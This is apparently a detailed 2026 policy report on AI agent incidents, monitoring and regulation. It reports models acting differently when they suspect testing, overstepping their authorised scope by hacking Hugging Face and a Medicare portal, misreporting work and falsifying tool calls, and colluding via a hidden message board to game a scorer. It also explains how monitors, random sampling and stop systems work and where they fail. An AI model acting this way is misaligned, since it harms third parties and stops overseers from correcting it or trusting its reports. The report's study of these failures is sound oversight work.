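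The models may also have noticed that they were being tested. Transformer raised the concern that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found mentions of being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that, because Astra showed so much awareness of being evaluated and there were only three days for testing, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

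If Astra suspected it was being tested, it could look safer in OpenAI's test and more dangerous in AISI's. A model that suspects a trap has a reason to leave a decoy alone, but it has less reason to avoid deceiving the software developers around it if it thinks they are simulated.

Some evidence counts against this explanation for the decoy result. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning about the test mostly concerned whether the task was deliberately impossible, whereas Sol also reasoned about how the decoy had been set up. Sol still attacked the decoy. This evidence is weak because a model can suspect something without writing it down.

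OpenAI notes that AISI's result would be notably weaker evidence if Astra attacked only when it correctly identified its targets as simulated. AISI was running further experiments on this question. But the Claude models in the summer's incidents had also called real systems simulated before acting against them, so a model's claim that its targets are simulated offers little reassurance. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt such behaviour outside a simulation.

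Replays of real work should be harder to recognise as tests. In OpenAI's June study, GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones to be tests, while it recognised traditional tests nearly every time. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that Astra behaves better than Sol in ordinary coding work, but it is little evidence of how either model would behave on a hard cyber task with an open connection.

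A developer can reasonably trust Astra more than Sol for routine work, but these results don't justify using the model's restraint as the only barrier in a cyber test. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the attacks AISI saw, and that sandboxing and monitoring may also be needed. It warns that both could become less reliable as models improve.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

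News that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came out on the same day as AISI's results. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about the work it had done.

The two faults make each other worse. If an agent exceeds its scope but reports this honestly, the user can undo some of the damage and tighten the limit. If the report is false, the user may give the same agent more access next time.

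Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", a tendency to make less effort when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and ensuring it did not take unsafe or unauthorised actions. Setting how much credit a grader gives for stopping involves the same trade-off. A model trained to keep going on hard tasks will be more likely to keep going when the only remaining routes are forbidden, unless training reliably penalises those routes.

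The decision is a rare public example of a developer holding back a finished model because of its behavior rather than its capabilities. It also suggests that a new version of a model can be worse at keeping limits than the last, so a developer has to repeat the tests for every version.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, nearly two months after shelving 6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to one that had kept 6.1 from release, and it showed more signs of noticing tests. Zvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow, so he sees similar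 scores as falling behind. Jain had described OpenAI's bar without giving a failure rate, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how far 6.1 fell below it or by how much 6.2 passed.

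## How are breaches noticed, and who can stop a run?

GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 2 of 500 simulated runs, even though the scope was clearly written. A developer that runs thousands of tests has to expect some breaches, so it needs a way to notice them and someone with the authority to stop the run. At OpenAI, staff saw signs of trouble in May and June 2026, but the agents were still breaking into systems in mid-July.

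### Before, during and after a run

A developer can look for breaches at three points, and each kind of audit misses things that another can find.

| Audit | What it examines | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before a run | Connections, credentials, prompt and task | An open connection, a missing control or an impossible task | Unknown flaws in permitted services, and what the model will do |
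| Monitoring during a run | The model's reasoning and actions, and signals from machines and networks | Misconduct that someone can still stop | Runs that the monitor doesn't cover, and behaviour it doesn't recognise |
| Review after a run | Stored transcripts and network logs | Patterns across many runs, including ones nobody was looking for at the time | Activity that nobody recorded or that falls outside the search |

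Checking beforehand works best against faults such as the open connection in Irregular's practice network. It would have helped much less against the flaws in OpenAI's package service, because nobody knew about them yet.

Reviewers need both transcripts and network logs. A transcript contains the model's reasoning, its commands and the results, so it usually shows why the model made a connection. But an agent may be able to falsify parts of it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident, though all the cases it found were small tests. A network log shows that a connection took place, whatever the transcript contains. It is less helpful when the model reaches an outside system indirectly, because a sandbox contacting a package service looks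 like ordinary use.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's technical report gives dates for what its staff saw and what they decided. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no stop, and the leaders who handle the July incident don't learn of the board |
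| 27 June | A security tool detects scanning inside the research environment, and responders trace it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package service fails, and responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it | OpenAI takes the service offline, revokes the agents' credentials and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | The repairs are in place | Cybersecurity tests resume |
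| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | At 12:03, a security tool flags unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service | At 17:37, responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks the test entirely |

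*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary, concludes that the team decided in May not to interfere, halt the work or tell its superiors. OpenAI's own account confirms that the team saw the activity and that leaders later lacked the information, but it doesn't describe a decision to stay silent. In both accounts, the observation did not reach anyone who would act on it.

The alert of 27 June was the clearest missed opportunity to stop the run. The responders worked out that agents in the ExploitGym test were using the package service as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The agents were scanning OpenAI's research environment, which was not their assigned target. OpenAI doesn't explain why staff let the run continue. They may have found the activity less alarming because scanning and break-ins are part of a hacking test.

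When the service failed a week later, the leaders in charge of the response did not know how important the message board was, so they just repaired the compromised service. If they had known that agents in separate tests were cooperating, they would have had a reason to keep the tests closed until they understood why. Agents were back on the internet within a day of the tests resuming.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a language model sorted through the company's security signals, and how several signals together revealed the intrusion. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

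Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind the attack, but it described a swarm of agents that seemed to run on a harness for security research. In hindsight, that description gave any developer running such tests good reason to search its own transcripts. OpenAI made the connection only after agents attacked its own infrastructure. In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first attempts to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. The next day, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found.

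### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises examining the agents' behaviour. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, all meant to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

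OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on these tests, so most never joined the message board. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. According to METR, they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

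A few agents objected, and OpenAI quotes some that called the hacking unethical and left the board. No monitor was reading their transcripts, so nobody was alerted when they objected.

The investigation can't establish why OpenAI missed the warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. Safeguards and OpenAI's own response were also out of scope. OpenAI is therefore the only source on what staff knew in May and June.

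The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so they had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that people did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR noticed no deliberate deception but is not confident it would have noticed any. The headline numbers are more reliable than the accounts of agents' motives, because METR could check the numbers against the message board's own files.

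### Which runs OpenAI now monitors

OpenAI's August rules require chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. For Astra-class models, the rules require it for all tool use. In the longer term, the company aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools.

If a rule requires monitoring only for models above a capability threshold, someone must judge each new model's capability before knowing whether to monitor it. It would be safer to monitor every new model by default and let staff remove the monitor once they have shown that the model falls below the threshold.

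OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out four automated layers followed by a human response. NDTV Profit describes the first three in some detail:

- Activation probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. They are cheap to run and deliberately oversensitive. The system also sends on a random 5% of the activity they pass.
- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Frontier training runs and staff use of Codex go straight to this layer.
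- An investigative agent looks at the context, including the purpose of the test and earlier parts of the transcript. It can also run code in isolation to check the evidence.

The random sample is useful mainly against behaviour that continues for some time. If the probes miss everything an agent does, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one of k separate pieces of its activity is

1 − 0.95^k.

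The chance that at least one act enters the sample is 5% for a single act and about 51% for 14. It takes 59 acts to reach 95%. A long campaign like the one in July would almost certainly be sampled, but a single forbidden upload probably wouldn't. The reviewer would still have to recognise the breach.

### The 30-minute rules

OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. The person paged may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

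Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue. On 27 June, responders needed a reason to stop it and didn't think they had one. Tracing the scanning to a cybersecurity test would not have been enough under the new rule, because it showed where the activity came from but not that the alert was false.

The rule might still not have applied that day, because the alert came from a network security tool and the 30-minute rules are part of chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI says it is developing triggers that will also cover security signals and unauthorised coordination between agents. Whether a similar alert now leads to a pause depends on the severity those triggers assign to it.

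The following example traces one alert through the procedure. The times and the breach are invented.

1. At 14:00, an agent in a frontier training run contacts a website that its task does not allow.
2. At 14:10, the agent's turn ends. The reviewer model reads its recent reasoning and tool calls and flags the contact.
3. At 14:15, an investigative agent confirms that the task gave no permission for internet access.
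4. At 14:18, the system rates the alert as severe and pages the person on call.
5. At 14:21, the responder opens the alert. The evidence is unclear, so the responder leaves the run going while colleagues check whether the website was really outside the company.
6. At 14:48, they still can't rule out a breach, and the 30 minutes since the page are over. They order a pause.
7. Within 35 seconds, the model stops producing output.
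8. Investigators secure the transcripts and logs, and the run stays closed until someone with the authority to restart it gives approval.

The responder could have ended the run at 14:21. Waiting until the deadline gave the agent another 27 minutes, so the deadline works best as an upper limit on how long the responder waits.

The delay can also be longer. Training runs are currently reviewed when a turn ends or when the agent summarises its earlier work, and OpenAI is moving towards gaps of no more than 30 minutes. If the review came 30 minutes after the contact, and the notification and decision then took 30 minutes each, the agent would have about an hour and a half before the decision was made. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face credentials to their message board 26 minutes after they first got data out of one of the company's servers. A procedure that worked as planned could still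 be too slow to prevent a theft like that, although it would have cut short the two days of activity that followed.

### Who can stop a run, and who can restart it

An order to stop is useful only if it reaches every copy of the model. On 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the research model's family, but six days later they found another version still running.

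OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, introduced in November, that connects every research workload that produces model output. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that each job has its own identifier and that the software running the model must request permission before it returns an answer. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room refuses permission. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. Any job in which the model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.

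If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, models covered by this protection stop producing output until it is working again. This is the right default for a safety system, though one fault could interrupt a lot of research. At launch, the protection covered frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other work within days. The company also keeps checking for models running outside the system.

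A monitor can now order a stop through Control Room, according to The Insider. In August, OpenAI was still working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page, and described fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as its end goal. Automatic stops make most sense when a false alarm does little harm, for instance when staff can resume a paused run from a saved state. They also remove the time people take to decide, which was more than half the delay in the example.

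Programs that a model has started can keep running after the model is stopped. METR found that agents had set up programs that sent information back to the message board after the agents had finished. Responders therefore also have to cut connections and revoke credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages.

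OpenAI is less clear about who may restart a run. It promises clearer rules, and its response plan lists approval of restoration among the decisions that need a named owner, but it has not published who holds that authority. The restart of 7 July suggests that the approver should have to read every alert linked to the run or the model. That decision was based only on the repaired package service and left out the earlier alerts about the same tests. With this requirement, the findings of 27 June would have been part of the decision. The approver also shouldn't be someone who is waiting for the results.

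### Would the new monitor have caught the breach?

In August, OpenAI estimated that its new monitors would have given more than a day's warning of the breach. In October, it reported that it had replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system. In the replay, according to Business Today, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

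The result makes it likely that the monitor can recognise behaviour of this kind, but it is weaker evidence than a live test. OpenAI had used lessons from this incident to improve the monitor, so the replay tested it on a case that had already informed its design. The recorded agents also couldn't react to being watched. The replay didn't test whether an alert would lead anyone to stop the run, and on 27 June the run continued after people received an alert. One successful replay also doesn't show how many false alarms the same settings would produce, and staff who receive too many may start to dismiss them.

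The transcripts were also unusually easy to read. The agents tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer, but METR found that they made little effort to disguise their reasoning. Future models may be less open, and Astra's written reasoning could be a less reliable signal under adversarial conditions.

Counting back from the Hugging Face breach also makes the alert sound earlier than it was. By OpenAI's timeline, agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. If the alert came just over 30 hours before the breach, it came about two days after the agents regained internet access.

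The incident of 20 September is better evidence, even though the breach was smaller, because the monitor flagged it during a live training run when nobody knew in advance what to look for. But one detection doesn't show how many contacts the monitor misses. OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and audits current internal traffic. If it published the results, they could help others estimate how many contacts are missed.

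### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic worked with Irregular to check for breaches it had missed. They reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, looking for evidence that it had.

The review found the problem months after live monitoring should have caught it. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring, or a more thorough reading of transcripts and network logs, could have revealed it sooner. A review also lets a developer search old records for new kinds of problems. Before July, few people would have thought to look for agents that had mistaken real companies for practice targets.

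The six affected runs are about one in 23,500 of those reviewed, but the true number may be higher. A review can leave out some of the records, as happened with the January incident, or miss a breach in a transcript it covers. Anthropic's July account gives no estimate of how often the second error occurred.

Two independent searches can provide a rough estimate. If one finds n₁ incidents, another finds n₂ and m appear in both, the total is about

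n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose each search finds six incidents, and four of these appear in both. The estimated total is nine, and the two searches have found eight between them, so about one remains undetected. With such small numbers, this estimate is only a rough guide. It will also be too low if both searches rely on the same AI model, because they will tend to miss the same incidents.

A reviewer can check for missing records by sampling what the agents did and looking for the record of each action. METR took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' board and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. A developer could do the same with network logs by sampling outside connections and tracing each to a run. Any connection without a matching transcript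 would point to a gap in the records.

METR's experience also shows how much an investigation depends on which transcripts are selected first. OpenAI initially gave it about 285, chosen by searching for signs of particular steps in the attack, a method that mostly finds more of what investigators already suspect. A later set of 1,196 came from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board, and it led METR to expand and revise its report considerably.

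Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator's questions about an attack from an attacker's. It switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI turned off the cyber classifiers for METR's work. To investigate a breach quickly, a company should arrange access to a suitable model beforehand.

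Even a search that works well leaves some questions open. Anthropic could not tell from its July review whether newer models behave better, or what the full effect was on the organisations involved. Transcripts record what the model did and saw, but finding out what happened afterwards on another organisation's systems requires that organisation's logs.

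## Who outside the company checks, and what does the law require?

People outside an AI company can usually check only what the company lets them see. When OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face breach, for example, it chose which dates they looked at. Most outsiders see only the system cards and incident reports that the company writes. A few organisations see transcripts and unreleased models, and in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

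### From visiting testers to embedded evaluators

Outside testers used to get a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development.

Some companies had already given outsiders earlier access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. In a separate exercise that METR (2026) described in March, an outside researcher looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while some METR staff received only a redacted version.

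Dario Amodei's pledge of 12 September went further, promising evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

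METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to the pledge. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings.

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. The table covers the arrangements with the clearest published terms.

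| Evaluator and company | What it can examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems that risk assessors use | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and snapshots, training data and flagged behaviour | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
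| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw reasoning, many transcripts and safety case documents | Can't publish results about internal-only models |

METR is also due to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training. Its findings are mainly for those researchers, so its work looks more like technical help than an audit.

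ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. The list includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, but doesn't mention network logs. Any agreement about contact with outside systems ought to give assessors access to those logs, because transcripts alone can be misleading.

### How much the evaluators can establish

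OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's September promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks, and OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not kept the promise.

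The restriction on internal-only models is especially serious here because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was internal-only. Transluce could study a similar model and be unable to publish anything about it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, so someone above management will see the evidence, but other companies and the public won't.

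Assessors also need to hear from staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. In May, an outsider who could read staff discussions might have learned about the agents' message board before OpenAI's leaders did. OpenAI replies that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

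Staff may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this.

The first results from inside Anthropic show that better access can let an outside reviewer disagree with the company in public. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping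 competitors. Readers can see METR's conclusions and a description of what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

Gyges thinks METR can't be a real check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The public disagreement in November counts somewhat against the worry about ties, but the point about authority still stands. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

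### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

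The accord extends outside assessment to companies that had not pledged it, and OpenAI now cites the accord as a reason for its own programme. But it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A promise to use an auditor also gives little assurance if the company can choose the auditor, the questions and the material. The accord does not give people the right to be told when a model has entered their systems.

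### What the binding rules cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not they have released the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that risk. The summaries are due every three months or on another written schedule, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills.

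SB 53 only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, as the California State Assembly analysis of the bill stresses. It doesn't set a safety standard. However, the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework. If a company writes a gate on internal use into that framework, the attorney general can enforce it, but the company can avoid this by leaving the gate out.

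A developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four ways:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
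- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The fourth trigger requires no injury, but it doesn't apply if the deception occurred in a test designed to bring it out. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer without deceiving its developer or hurting anyone will usually meet none of the four definitions.

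New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended version largely follows California's law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a nearly identical deception trigger. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write further rules, so the state could make the duties more specific without passing another law.

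The EU AI Act is harder to apply to an unreleased model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but its duties for such models fall only on providers that place them on the EU market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point, and one of its recitals excludes purely internal use that isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect people's rights. However, the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, expects companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, so work on a model they later sell is partly covered. A research model that its developer never sells probably isn't covered, although the recital's exception is harder to use once the model has entered someone else's systems.

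| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Covered, including internal use | Covered, including internal use | Partly, if the developer later sells the model; pure research mostly excluded |
| What triggers a report | The four kinds of incident above | Similar kinds of incident | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
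| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3% penalty would be $600 million, whereas the penalty for a single missed report in California would be at most $1 million.

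Illinois's SB 315 instead requires annual audits. These can reveal that a company has stopped following its own rules, even if no reportable incident has occurred. They are much too infrequent to catch a breach in progress, since a model may be trained, used by staff and replaced between two audits. They could still be useful if auditors sampled past runs and checked the network logs instead of reading only the policies.

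The United States has no equivalent federal statute, though the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into the industry.

### Testing the rules on the Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. A parliamentary hearing followed in October.

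SB 53 was in force at the time and applies to OpenAI. If nobody was hurt, the law would have required OpenAI to report the agent's unauthorised access to a government health portal only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI discovered the access in August, 10 to 40 days before it notified Australia on 10 September. If the case had met one of the definitions, a report on that day would have met a 15-day deadline provided that OpenAI had discovered the access on 26 August or later. Both New York's 72-hour deadline and the five days that the EU's Code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach would have passed whatever the discovery date. But New York's RAISE Act wasn't yet in force, and it is uncertain whether the EU rules would cover an intrusion in Australia, especially by a model that was not on the market.

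Even a prompt report would have gone to government offices outside Australia. SB 53 sends reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, the RAISE Act to New York's new office, and the Code mainly to the EU's AI Office. None of these rules requires the developer to tell the owner of the affected system. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, so the owner might not learn of the incident from the state either.

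Australia's own data breach rules can leave the same gap. They require organisations that hold personal information to assess a suspected breach, normally within 30 days, and to notify people at risk of serious harm. A government agency can't start that assessment until it suspects a breach, so if its own monitoring misses the intruder, it has to wait for the AI company to tell it.

The deadlines also start at discovery, so they would not include the roughly two months in which OpenAI didn't know about the access. A company can therefore delay its obligations by not looking. A better rule would require companies to search the logs of high-risk runs soon after they end, and set a short deadline for telling the owner of any system the model entered. The first message could be brief, because an owner mainly needs to know when the access occurred, which accounts the agent used and whom to contact.

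### Who is liable when a model breaks in

Laws against hacking assume the intruder is a person. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation, and Australia's main offence also depends on intent and knowledge. A model isn't a legal person, and the engineer who started the test may have believed it was offline. Prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company had the required state of mind, which might be easier if staff had seen earlier escapes and let the runs continue.

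Civil claims are more promising. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove their case, including that the company caused the harm and, for negligence, failed to take reasonable care.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI on two claims that do not depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit, filed on 16 November, accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general's office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI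 responds that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the suit seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on how a court would count violations. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack were one violation, the penalty would be $1.75 million, which is small for OpenAI. The other remedies could cost it much more. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky practices.

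Who pays is also unsettled when a developer and an evaluator share the mistake, as Anthropic and Irregular did. Their contract can divide the cost, but it can't stop an injured third party from suing both. Proving a loss may also be difficult, because a company may spend weeks investigating an intrusion that took little or nothing of value.

### Should the law require a gate before internal use?

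None of these laws requires a developer to pass an outside check before its staff start using a new model. One reason to require such a check, according to Apollo Research, is that some of the most severe risks arise during internal use, long before release. Another is that the company gains from getting a model to its researchers early, while part of the risk falls on people who had no say in the decision, such as the users of an Australian health portal.

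How much a gate slows development depends on what it requires. Apollo's work at OpenAI will last four months. A review of that length for every snapshot would stop most development, and might encourage companies to stretch the definition of a test so that staff could start work without a review.

Secrecy is a harder problem because outside reviewers need sensitive details about training and security to judge a model properly, and each person given access makes a leak more likely. If the company redacts the evidence, as Anthropic did, the public has to trust the reviewers' verdict.

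The tests may also be too weak to support a legal verdict. Anthropic's 24-hour review missed the most worrying behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview, and Apollo did not consider its three days of tests on GPT-6 Astra substantial evidence. If the law required models to pass tests like these, a pass could give a company a defence in court without making anyone much safer.

These objections are strong against a law that requires proof that a model is well behaved, but much weaker against one that requires checks of the systems around it. Before internal use begins, an inspector could confirm that someone has tested every route to outside systems, that monitoring covers the model and that a stop order works. Most of this takes hours or days and reveals little about how the company trained the model. Like any advance check, it would still miss unknown flaws in permitted services. The law could reserve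 longer outside reviews of the model itself for large jumps in capability. To cover the incidents that began in training and testing, it would also have to apply the shorter checks from the first run in which a model uses tools.
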